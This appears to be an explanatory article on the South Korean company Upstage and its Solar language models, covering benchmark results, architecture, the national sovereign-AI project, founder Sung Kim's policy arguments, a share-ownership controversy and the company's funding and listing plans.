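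Upstage also released Solar 10.7B-Instruct, which had extra training in answering questions. The team first trained it on sample questions and answers, then on pairs of answers in which one was better than the other. For the final version, the team averaged the parameters of two such models, one stronger at mathematics and the other stronger on most of the remaining tests. It took first place on the leaderboard.

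The leaderboard averaged scores from six tests. One, TruthfulQA, checks whether a model repeats common misconceptions. The other five covered science questions, common sense, general knowledge and school mathematics, and the last column below gives their average.

| Model | Parameters (billions) | Trained to follow instructions | Average of six | TruthfulQA | Average of other five |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
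| Solar 10.7B-Instruct | 11 | Yes | 74.2 | 71.4 | 74.8 |
| Qwen 72B | 72 | No | 73.6 | 60.2 | 76.3 |
| Mixtral 8x7B-Instruct | 47 | Yes | 72.6 | 64.6 | 74.2 |
| Solar 10.7B | 11 | No | 66.0 | 45.0 | 70.2 |
| Qwen 14B | 14 | No | 65.9 | 49.4 | 69.2 |
| Mistral 7B | 7 | No | 61.0 | 42.2 | 64.7 |

Korean newspapers emphasised Solar's win over Qwen, a model by the Chinese company Alibaba with more than six times as many parameters. But Qwen had no instruction training, and it was ahead of Solar on five of the six tests taken together. Solar led overall because of the sixth, TruthfulQA. Sanghoon Kim had explained in September that the team saw considerable room for improvement on that test, because untuned models scored only in the 40s. Solar's other notable win, over Mixtral, was sounder, because Mixtral had also had instruction training and Solar led with or without TruthfulQA.

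Comparing the untuned base models, Solar 10.7B and Mistral 7B, gives better evidence about depth up-scaling itself. Solar scored five points higher, but it had both extra layers and extra training. The paper includes no version of Mistral 7B with only the extra training, so the gain could have come from either the layers or the training.

Sung Kim is the last of the paper's eighteen authors and one of five corresponding authors. According to the paper's contribution statement, Sanghoon Kim led the work on the model, Chanjun Park led the data and evaluation, Wonsung Lee led the adaptation to particular uses, and Hwalsuk Lee ran the project overall. Sung Kim has no listed role. It is fair to credit Sung Kim with leading the company that made Solar, but there is no evidence that Sung Kim invented depth up-scaling.

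### Later comparisons

Cao and colleagues, at the University of Sheffield, ran the comparison that the Solar paper lacked. They took three newer models and trained each on 1.5 billion tokens, once without added layers and once after enlarging it by half with Solar's method. They also tried methods that insert new layers between the existing ones. These are the average scores on seven tests:

| Starting model | No added layers | Solar's method | LLaMA Pro | Optimal transport |
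|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 48.6 | 48.0 | 50.6 | 52.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 66.3 | 64.2 | 68.5 | 68.8 |
| Qwen3 8B | 73.6 | 72.4 | 73.8 | 74.5 |

With Solar's method, every model performed slightly worse than it did with the same training and no new layers. The method also took almost 23 hours for the larger Llama, compared with about 13 for Cao and colleagues' own method.

Their method builds each new layer by blending the two layers around it. It first pairs up the parts of those layers that do similar work, using optimal transport, a mathematical technique for finding the best overall match between two sets. It then sets the new layer's output to zero. Each layer adds its output to its input, so a layer with zero output passes its input on unchanged, and the enlarged model initially performs exactly as well as the original. LLaMA Pro, an earlier method, also sets the output of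 its inserted layers to zero, but those layers are copies of existing ones.

Copying layers does not seem to be the weakness of Solar's method. When Cao and colleagues inserted a plain copy of each layer next to the original in the top half of the larger Llama and set the copy's output to zero, the score was 68.82, nearly the same as the 68.84 with optimal transport. Both methods trained only the new layers, which preserved what the model already knew, whereas Solar's method retrains everything. The table's last two columns therefore can't be compared fairly with the first two. The first two can be compared fairly with each other, and Solar's method does worse on all three models.

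However, 1.5 billion tokens is very little training for a language model, and a damaged join between layers may need more to recover. Dahyun Kim and colleagues do not report how much training they used. The Sheffield results show that depth up-scaling is a poor choice for a short training run, but not how much it contributed to Solar 10.7B.

### Solar Pro, Solar Pro 2 and new investors

Upstage used depth up-scaling again for its next model. Its public description of the model, *Solar Pro Preview* (September 2024), reports that the team used an improved version of the method to enlarge Microsoft's Phi-3-medium from 14 to 22 billion parameters. Kim promoted the model as the most intelligent one that could run on a single graphics processor, the type of chip used for AI. Upstage released the full version in December. Amazon's announcement, *Upstage Releases Next Generation Solar Pro Generative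 AI LLM on AWS* (2024), advertised a 50% improvement over Solar 10.7B, by then renamed Solar Mini, but did not name the tests behind that figure.

Solar Pro 2, with 31 billion parameters, followed in July 2025. It had a quick chat mode and a step-by-step reasoning mode, and it could use other software to carry out tasks. According to The Asia Business Daily's *Registered as a Global Frontier Model by Artificial Analysis... First in Korea*, it was the only Korean model in the testing company Artificial Analysis's index of leading models. KoreaTechDesk placed it above OpenAI's GPT-4.1 (53 points) and the Chinese model Kimi K2 (about 58). Beating GPT-4.1 was less impressive than it sounded because GPT-4.1 had no reasoning mode, which helps with the mathematics and coding problems in the index. Still, this was an outside test of a fairly small model. Artificial Analysis now lists Solar Pro 2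 as superseded by Solar Pro 3.

In April 2024 Upstage raised 100 billion won ($72 million) from SK Networks, the telephone company KT, the state-owned Korea Development Bank and others. Bloomberg's *AI Startup Upstage Secures $72 Million for US, Asian Expansion* (2024) reported plans to expand first in the United States, then in Japan and Southeast Asia. Orders for the company's document software and Solar came to about 10 billion won in the first quarter of 2024, twice the total for all of 2023, according to KED Global's *Korea's AI startup Upstage raises $72 mn for global expansion*.

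In August 2025 the Korea Development Bank led a further round of 62 billion won, or about $45 million, with Amazon and the chipmaker AMD among the investors. VentureSquare's *Upstage secures 62 billion won in investment* put the total raised since the founding at about 200 billion won. Upstage also agreed to make Amazon's cloud service its preferred place to build and train future Solar models, and to sell jointly with Amazon to governments and regulated industries, according to Amazon's *Upstage and AWS Join Forces to Drive AI Innovation in APAC* (2025).

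## The national AI project, Upstage's expansion and Kim's public positions, mid-2025 to December 2026

In August 2025, the month Amazon and AMD invested in Upstage, the South Korean government chose the company for its Sovereign AI Foundation Model Project. Sovereign AI means AI models that a country builds and controls itself. The science ministry runs the project with two state agencies, one for computing power and one for data. *Upstage IPO faces scrutiny after Han Dong-hoon's election victory* (Jun, 2026) lists the other four teams as Naver Cloud, SK Telecom, NC AI and LG AI Research. Each team receives funding, data and high-performance computing.

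The ministry reviews the teams' models in stages and drops teams along the way. Four teams took part in the second review, in August 2026. Jung Dan-bi (2026) reports in *독파모 2차도 이변 없었다* that Naver Cloud and NC AI were no longer among them and that Motif Technologies had joined through an additional call. Upstage entered Solar Open in the first review and Solar Open 2 in the second.

### Solar Open

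Solar Open, from January 2026, has 102.6 billion parameters, about ten times as many as Solar 10.7B. *Solar Open Technical Report* (Sungrae Park, Sanghoon Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a mixture of experts. Each of its 48 layers has 128 sub-networks, or experts, and uses eight of them for each token, plus one that handles every token. The model therefore uses only 12 billion parameters for any one token, which keeps the computation needed to train and run it fairly low. The team chose this size because it had 480 Nvidia B200 chips and about three months for the main training.

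Korean makes up only 0.8% of the indexed web, so Korean text was scarce. Of the 19.7 trillion training tokens, 13 trillion were general English, 3.7 trillion were mathematics and code, and 1.1 trillion were general Korean. The team used Solar Pro 2 and other models with permissive licences to generate 4.5 trillion of these tokens. This synthetic text made up 10% of the data at the start of training and 64% at its peak. Meanwhile, the quality filter became stricter, until it kept only the most educational 35%. One passage in the report describes all 4.5 trillion synthetic tokens as Korean, which is hard to reconcile with the figure of 1.1 trillion for general Korean text.

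Park and colleagues state that they built Solar Open from scratch, whereas Solar 10.7B had started from Mistral's parameters. They followed other models' published designs, keeping the expert settings close to those of OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b and the Chinese model GLM-4.5. They also used answers from the smaller GLM-4.5-Air to help train a program that rates how hard a question is. Using a published design is common practice and does not make one model a copy of another. A team that has trained all the parameters itself can also do so again without help from the company that published the design, which is what matters for sovereign AI.

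In Upstage's own testing, Solar Open beat gpt-oss-120b set to high reasoning on eight of 13 Korean tests. Its biggest lead was in medicine, 84.4 to 75.8. It lost on all three mathematics tests, on following instructions and on a test of Korean linguistics. Of the 17 English tests, it won two, tied one and lost 14.

The safety training covers 38 categories of risk. The team trained the model to refuse clearly harmful requests, such as those about bomb-making, and explain the danger. For subjects such as suicide, where a bare refusal could do harm, they trained it to give a supportive answer and point to professional help. They also trained it on harmless questions that look dangerous, such as those about historical atrocities, to keep it from refusing too often. A later stage of training rewarded appropriate refusals and safe answers. The published results include no safety test, so they do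 not show how well the training worked.

### Solar Open 2

When Solar Open came out, the team expected to enlarge it to about 200 billion parameters by depth up-scaling, the layer-stacking method behind Solar 10.7B. Solar Open 2, which Upstage released as an open-weight model on 22 July 2026, instead has the same 48 layers but more experts, with 320 per layer. The experts hold most of its 250 billion parameters, 15 billion of which are active for each token.

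Upstage designed the model for agents, programs that carry out long tasks in many steps and have to keep track of what they have done. The *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026), by Park, Sanghoon Kim and colleagues, gives the model's limit as about a million tokens at once, up from 128,000. Ordinary attention, the part of a language model that relates each token to the ones before it, needs a great deal of computation at that length, because doubling the text roughly quadruples the comparisons. Solar Open 2 uses ordinary attention in only 12 of its 48 layers. The other 36 use linear attention, which keeps a fixed-size summary and updates it with each token. This cuts memory and computation for long texts to about a quarter.

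The summary is a table of numbers, $S$. For each token the layer computes a key $k$, which determines where to write, a value $v$, which is what to write, and a strength $\beta$. Leaving out a gradual fading of old entries, the update is

$$S_t=S_{t-1}-\beta\,k\,(k^\top S_{t-1})+\beta\,k\,v^\top$$

If $k$ has length 1, the entry stored under that key becomes

$$k^\top S_t=(1-\beta)\,k^\top S_{t-1}+\beta\,v^\top$$

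With $\beta=1$ the new value replaces the old one, and with a smaller $\beta$ the two blend. Standard versions keep $\beta$ between 0 and 1. Solar Open 2 allows values up to 2, so $1-\beta$ can be negative and the old entry can change sign. This makes some kinds of counting possible. For example, if $v$ is zero and $\beta$ is close to 2, each new token flips the entry's sign, so the sign shows whether the number of tokens so far is odd or even.

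In trials on a 10-billion-parameter model, the sign change cut the text needed to reach a given error level by only about 1%. Most of the gain came from combining linear attention with the removal of the usual word-position signals, which cut the text needed by about 17%.

The team also copied 5.69 billion parameters, 2.3% of the new model, from Solar Open. In a trial with 200 billion parameters, copying parameters this way cut the text needed to reach a certain error level from 21.5 billion to 12.6 billion tokens. The saving of about 9 billion tokens is less than a thousandth of the roughly 12 trillion used in the full training. The trial therefore shows that copying sped up early training, but not that it made the finished model better or much cheaper to train.

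For the main stage of training, the team reduced a pool of 20 trillion tokens to 10 trillion, of which 60% were synthetic and more than 80% English. At the launch, Kim credited the model's better Korean to a large increase in Korean data, according to Ahn Se-jun's *업스테이지, 독파모 2차 '솔라 오픈2' 공개* (2026). That may be true, since Solar Open's data included only 1.1 trillion tokens of general Korean, but Korean and all other non-English languages together made up less than 2 trillion tokens in the new model's main training stage.

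Upstage then trained twelve specialist models, in fields such as mathematics, coding and web search, and combined their skills in one model. The main model writes an answer to each practice question, and training moves its probabilities for each next token towards those of the specialist in that field. One specialist covers safety and another covers declining to answer. The report does not break down their training data as the January report did with its 38 categories.

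### How good is its Korean?

Upstage compared Solar Open 2 with other models on nine Korean tests. Three are Upstage's own, so the last column gives the average of the six public ones.

| Model | Average of nine | Average of six public tests |
|---|---|---|
| Solar Open 2 | 85.4 | 83.9 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 84.9 | 83.6 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 80.8 | 83.0 |
| MiMo-V2.5 | 77.5 | 76.2 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 69.6 | 67.9 |
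| Solar Open | 67.0 | 75.6 |

Solar Open 2 comes first either way, but its lead over GPT-5.4 mini shrinks from almost five points to one on the public tests. Most of the difference comes from Ko-GDPval, Upstage's set of 170 office tasks such as preparing a spreadsheet or a report for a regulator. Solar Open 2 scored 86.8 on it, GPT-5.4 mini 59.4 and the first Solar Open 3.4. Upstage had also built OfficeVerse, a system that generates practice tasks of the same kind. The team removed material that overlapped with the tests, but Solar Open 2 had still been trained on the format. GPT-5.4 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 are their makers' cheaper, faster models, so the table doesn't compare Solar Open 2 with the best American models.

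In a blind comparison of answers across 835 turns of Korean conversation, Solar Open 2 won 44.1% and DeepSeek-V4-Flash 26.6%. Solar Open 2's lead was widest on alignment, honesty and safety. Park and colleagues attribute this to local norms, such as which requests count as harmful in Korea.

Kim made a bolder comparison in June, before the release. According to Lee Na-yeon (2026), in *AI 모델부터 포털까지*, Upstage reported that a preview version scored 98% on τ²-bench, a test of agents, against 98.5% for Fable 5, one of Anthropic's top models. The test can't distinguish between models that both score close to the maximum. Solar Open 2 scored 19.6 on the banking part of τ³-bench, the successor to τ²-bench. The preview's score of 44.4 on the Artificial Analysis index is better evidence. Kim presented it as an official outside score, and Upstage put it at the level of Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.

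At the July launch, Kim also promoted Solar Open 2 as practical, saying it can run on two B200 chips, compared with recent models that need 16. Running it on two chips requires a version compressed by Upstage's partner Nota, because at the usual two bytes per parameter the model takes up 500 gigabytes, more than two B200s can hold.

Both technical reports name Kim among the "Contributors" and not the "Core Contributors". As with Solar 10.7B, Kim's part was to lead the company.

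### The second review

On 18 August 2026 the ministry announced that LG AI Research, SK Telecom and Upstage had advanced and Motif had been eliminated. Two days later the ministry published the top score and the average for each part of the review, as Seo Hyo-bin (2026) reports in *독파모 2차 세부 평가 공개*.

| Part | Maximum | Average of four teams | Top score | Top team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis tests | 25 | 9.48 | 11.9 | Motif |
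| State agency's tests | 15 | 13.05 | 13.4 | SK Telecom |
| Ten outside experts | 35 | 28.75 | 29.5 | LG |
| 49 heads of AI start-ups | 15 | 10.53 | 11.6 | SK Telecom |
| 185 members of the public | 10 | 7.03 | 7.6 | LG |

Upstage did not come top in any of the five parts. The ministry did not publish the other scores, so Upstage's place among the three survivors is unknown. The margins were small, with only 2.4 points out of 35 between the experts' highest- and lowest-scoring teams. Safety was one of seven subjects in the state agency's tests, but the teams' totals were too close to reveal much about safety.

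Motif lost despite the best result on the Artificial Analysis tests. Jung Hyun-jung (2026) reports in *독파모 2차전, 벤치마크 1위도 탈락* that Ryu Je-myung, the vice-minister in charge, attributed the loss to a lower usability rating. The weight the ministry gave usability suited Upstage, which had spent the summer promoting AI for practical office work. The experts also checked whether each model met a minimum standard of independence. Critics had wanted stricter rules on this after the first review.

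The three remaining teams will get more B200 chips. In the final stage, Upstage plans to offer its model to the public through the web portal Daum and to add more Asian languages (Ahn and Seo, 2026, *'국가대표 AI' 2차 관문 넘은 LG·SKT·업스테이지*).

### Kim's case for sovereign AI

On 12 June 2026 the US government placed Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 under export control and barred foreign nationals from using them. Four days later, at a press event in Seoul, Kim cited this as a lesson for South Korea. He said AI had become "a strategic national asset" (translated by Lee Gyu-lee, 2026, in *Upstage launches AI agent strategy with new ecosystem push*) and that a country that owns the technology can cut off the supply whenever it likes. He said Chinese models would not solve the problem, because China could do the same.

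According to Ahn Se-jun (2026), in *'美 미토스 사태'가 낳은 교훈*, Kim called the government's supply of chips well timed but asked for at least ten times the current support. Kim thought the money could achieve something because South Korea is one of the few countries with its own chips, data centres, cloud services, software and applications.

The argument is strongest as a case for insurance. A country that loses access to foreign models cannot assemble a research team, a stock of Korean data and hundreds of chips within a month. It has to have them already, and keep them in use, in years when buying from abroad would be cheaper. The June order, which came from an ally, showed that the risk was real.

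Kim's point about China is weaker. China could stop releasing new models, but it cannot take back an open-weight model that Korean companies have already downloaded. DeepSeek-V4-Flash is open-weight, and in Upstage's own tests it scored within half a point of Solar Open 2 in Korean. As long as such releases continue, South Korea can have a fallback of similar quality without paying to train one. It would still depend on another country for the next version and have no say in what the model learned about disputed Korean subjects.

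A Korean model does not end the dependence on the United States either, because Upstage trained Solar Open on Nvidia chips, which the US government could also restrict. A finished model would keep running on chips already in Korea, but Upstage might never be able to train its successor. So it matters how the state spends the money. Importing ten times as many chips would improve Korean models but leave the chip supply just as exposed to US restrictions.

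The size of the request is also hard to judge. Solar Open 2 competes with open-weight models of similar size and would only partly replace the models that Washington withdrew. Kim could reply that this is why ten times the support is necessary, but the leading American companies keep improving their models, and even that much may not be enough to catch up. Kim also has a financial interest in the request, since Upstage would receive part of the money.

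The government has moved partly toward Kim's position. When the ministry announced the August result, it promised more chips and said it was discussing a new support system that would go beyond existing methods, according to Ahn Se-jun (2026), in *독파모 3강에 LG AI연구원·SKT·업스테이지*.

### Daum and Timely

At the same June event, Kim launched "Upstage Company", a group comprising Upstage and two businesses it had just bought, AXZ and Timely. AXZ, which Upstage bought from the internet company Kakao, operates Daum, a long-established South Korean web portal. Timely's customers can use 70 models, including Solar, from 12 companies and build agents that keep working online when the user's computer is off.

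AXZ planned to add AI summaries and follow-up conversations to Daum's search in July and to extend them to all searches by the end of the year. It also planned a news agent that gathers articles on a chosen subject overnight and delivers a summary in the morning. It wants to combine Solar with partners' databases for shopping, restaurants and property, so that someone could ask for a student laptop under 1.5 million won and get a recommendation.

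Kim explained the purchase of Daum by estimating how much use it could bring to Solar. If ten million daily visitors make ten searches each, Solar has to process 100 million requests a day. Kim expects Upstage's income to grow with the number of tokens its models process, but his estimate doesn't account for who would pay. People search for free, so Upstage needs money from advertisers, partners or some other source to cover the computing power used for each AI answer.

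Upstage's model in the national project is Solar Open 2, but companies that pay for Solar get Solar Pro 4, which went on sale in August. Kim wrote on Facebook that Solar Pro 4 is 20 to 30% better than Solar Open 2 at document work, operating a computer through typed commands and using tools over several turns (Lee Na-yeon, 2026, *업스테이지, 하반기 AI 모델 2연타*).

### Ha Jung-woo's shares

Upstage's public funding has drawn political attention. Besides the national project, Upstage obtained 560 billion won (about $370 million) from the Korea National Growth Fund, a government-backed investor in strategic industries. The company plans to spend more than half of it on chips and other computing resources.

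Ha Jung-woo, a former Naver AI researcher, was the president's senior secretary for AI from June 2025 to April 2026, and owned Upstage shares while in office. The government selected Upstage for the national AI project two months after Ha started. Ha then ran in a parliamentary by-election in Busan and lost to Han Dong-hoon, a former justice minister, on 3 June 2026. During the campaign, Han called it a serious conflict of interest that Upstage had won a place in the project and money from the fund while Ha was AI secretary.

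Upstage replied, according to Jun, that Ha became an outside adviser on AI education in 2021, with Naver's approval, and was paid in shares to be earned gradually over six years. When Ha entered government, the 4,444 unearned shares went back to Kim, the company's largest shareholder, at their face value of 100 won each. The other 5,556 went into a blind trust, as the law on public officials requires.

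Hong Jong-ki, a lawyer close to Han, finds the transfer to Kim suspicious. Kim paid about 444,000 won for shares worth at least 44 million won, based on reports that they traded for tens of thousands of won each. Hong suggests that Ha may have transferred them to Kim intending to take them back after leaving office.

The numbers fit Upstage's account. The two lots total 10,000 shares, and Ha would have earned 5,556 of them after 40 of 72 months. Agreements of this kind often return unearned shares to the company or its founder at a nominal price. The transfer therefore looks like the result of a formula, though there could still have been a private promise to give the shares back. At the June event, Kim said that Ha no longer held any Upstage shares and that, as far as Kim knew, Ha had disposed of them all.

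Ha's shareholding and the timing of the selection are facts, but it is only alleged that Ha influenced the selection or had an arrangement with Kim. Selling the shares after leaving office would not settle whether Ha had a conflict of interest while in office.

### The listing and Nvidia

The dispute came as Upstage was preparing to go public. In December 2025 it had appointed KB Securities and Mirae Asset Securities to manage the share sale, and by June 2026 it was aiming to list on the Kospi, South Korea's main stock market, by the end of the year. Cha (2026), in *Upstage eyes $3.3B valuation as AI startup races toward year-end IPO*, cites industry sources who put its value at 3.5 to 5 trillion won in recent meetings with investors. Investors had valued it at just over 1 trillion won in April, when it raised 180 billion won in the first part of its Series C round. An investment banker told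 Jun that much of the valuation rested on the national project and could fall if investors came to think that Upstage's ties to Ha had helped it.

On 9 November Upstage, which was still raising money privately, announced that Nvidia would join the second part of its funding round, Lee Na-yeon (2026) reports in *업스테이지, 아마존·AMD 이어 엔비디아 투자 받는다*. Upstage did not disclose the amount or the size of the stake. Kim, still chief executive, welcomed the investment as a way to strengthen the company's own models and compete abroad. Upstage plans to use the money from the round to improve Solar, hire staff and expand in the United States and Japan.
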